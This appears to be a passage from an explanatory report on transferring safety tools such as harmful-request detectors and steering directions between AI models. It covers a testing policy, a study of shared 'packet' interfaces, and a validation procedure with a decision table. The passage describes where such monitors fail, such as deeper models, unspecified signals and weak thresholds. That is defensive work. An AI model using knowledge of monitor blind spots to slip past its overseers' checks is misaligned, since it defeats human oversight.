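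Some developers have had rules that reduce testing for a new model, but the known example depended on capability. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, the company's policy required comprehensive safety evaluations when a model was notably more capable than the last one to undergo them, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition relative to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested the safeguards with new and harder assessments and experimented with interpretability methods in the model's alignment assessment.

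### Agreeing on an interface before training

Engineers might avoid searching for matches altogether if models shared an interface from the start. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes publishing a specification that developers follow when they train their models. It defines a packet, which is a list of numbers with an agreed meaning, the point in the computation where a model produces it, and what a receiving model must be able to do with it. In one version, developers add a term to the training loss:

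loss = task loss + λ × (error in the packet's agreed meaning)

The weight λ sets how strongly training enforces the agreed meaning. A later model trained to the same specification can then exchange packets with earlier ones without a map for each pair.

Bagheri first tested whether this extra training matters. Eight small models all learned a retrieval task perfectly, but only four were trained on the packet's meaning. When those four exchanged packets with each other, they answered correctly 100% of the time, compared with 36% for the other four. Models with equal ability therefore don't automatically develop compatible representations.

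The approach also worked between architectures. Bagheri trained 50 transformers and 50 gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks and tested all 2,500 pairings in each direction. On average, recovery was 0.83 higher with a packet from the correct input than with one from a corrupted input when transferring from transformers to GRUs, and 0.79 higher when transferring from GRUs to transformers. Two of the 50 GRUs were unsuitable because they failed a separate check of their behaviour, and a simpler GRU design didn't learn the task well enough to be included.

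Exchanging packets at a fixed layer did not work reliably in models with more layers. The original transformers had two layers and exchanged packets at a particular point in the second. When Bagheri used the same point in four-layer models, average recovery fell to 0.685, with a worst case of 0.19, even when a model received its own packet. Defining the point by its role, as the final state before the answer, restored reliable recovery.

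Models also share only what the specification covers. In another experiment, the packet had to carry four facts, but the specification defined the meaning of only three. Receiving models read those three correctly 95% of the time and the fourth 26% of the time, which is close to chance. Each model still stored all four facts, but in its own form. Similarly, if a specification defined a signal for poisons but none for fraud, models could fail to read each other's fraud signals.

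The experiments were very small. The basic transformers had two layers with a width of 16, and the models in the first test had 2,816 parameters each. Bagheri also tested image models but no pretrained language models, and calls defining meanings for such models an open challenge. The company can't apply the method to two finished models, because the method requires both to be trained on the shared specification.

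Bagheri distinguishes observed transfer from conformance, and the distinction also applies to transferred neurons. Observed transfer means that an exchange worked on the packets tested. Strong conformance requires a receiving model to respond correctly to every valid packet in every permitted use. In one experiment, models were 100% accurate with packets that other models had naturally produced, but 93.75% accurate with idealised packets meant to express the same content. Bagheri doesn't call this a breach of the protocol, because no one had shown that the idealised packets were valid.

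Successful exchange can also change performance. When one kind of image model used packets from another kind instead of its own, recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.36. When the second kind used packets from the first, recovery rose from 0.39 to 0.47.

### A procedure for the company

If the company still wants to try a transfer, it can test the transferred tool early against one built directly in the new model, so that less work is wasted if the transfer fails.

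1. **Set the criteria.** Before looking at any results, decide the highest acceptable failure rate, false-alarm rate and loss of general ability. Divide the prompts into separate sets for fitting, calibration and final testing.
2. **Carry the candidate.** Fit the map on prompts that cover the dangerous requests and use the new model's chat format. Try several layers at a similar relative depth.
3. **Compare it with controls.** Build a native tool from the same prompts if the labels allow it. Also test at least 19 random directions of the same length, or 19 random sets of neurons of the same size. If the carried tool beats all 19, the chance of that happening by luck is 5%.
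4. **Recalibrate.** Set the threshold on at least 1,000 harmless prompts, and more for a target below 1%. For steering, try a range of strengths on the calibration set, then fix one.
5. **Test held-out and rare cases.** Use about 300 independent dangerous prompts for each claim of a failure rate below 1%. Add separate tests for disguises, long prompts, other languages, images and tool calls. Compare the old and new models prompt by prompt.
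6. **Test the whole system.** Include the real instructions, tools and other safeguards, and test every interface that customers use. Ask people to attack the system, then run the monitor on live traffic without letting it block anything, to measure its false alarms.
7. **Record the decision.** Keep the exact model versions, all results and any failed attempts, together with the reasons for accepting or rejecting the transfer.

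The table lists results that should lead the company to reject the transfer, or at least limit what it claims.

| Result in the new model | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| The native tool works as well or better | Use the native tool |
| Random controls have a similar effect | Reject the carried tool as a specific control |
| No threshold meets both the catch-rate and false-alarm limits | Retrain the detector or use a text classifier |
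| Switching off the matched neurons doesn't reduce refusals | Use them only as a detector, if they pass those tests |
| The average is good but one category or language fails | Add examples of the failure, rebuild the tool and test it again |
| Steering damages ordinary answers at every useful strength | Don't steer with it |
| The tool passes but the whole system fails | Delay deployment and fix the system |

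If the engineers change the tool after seeing the final results, they need fresh prompts for the next test.
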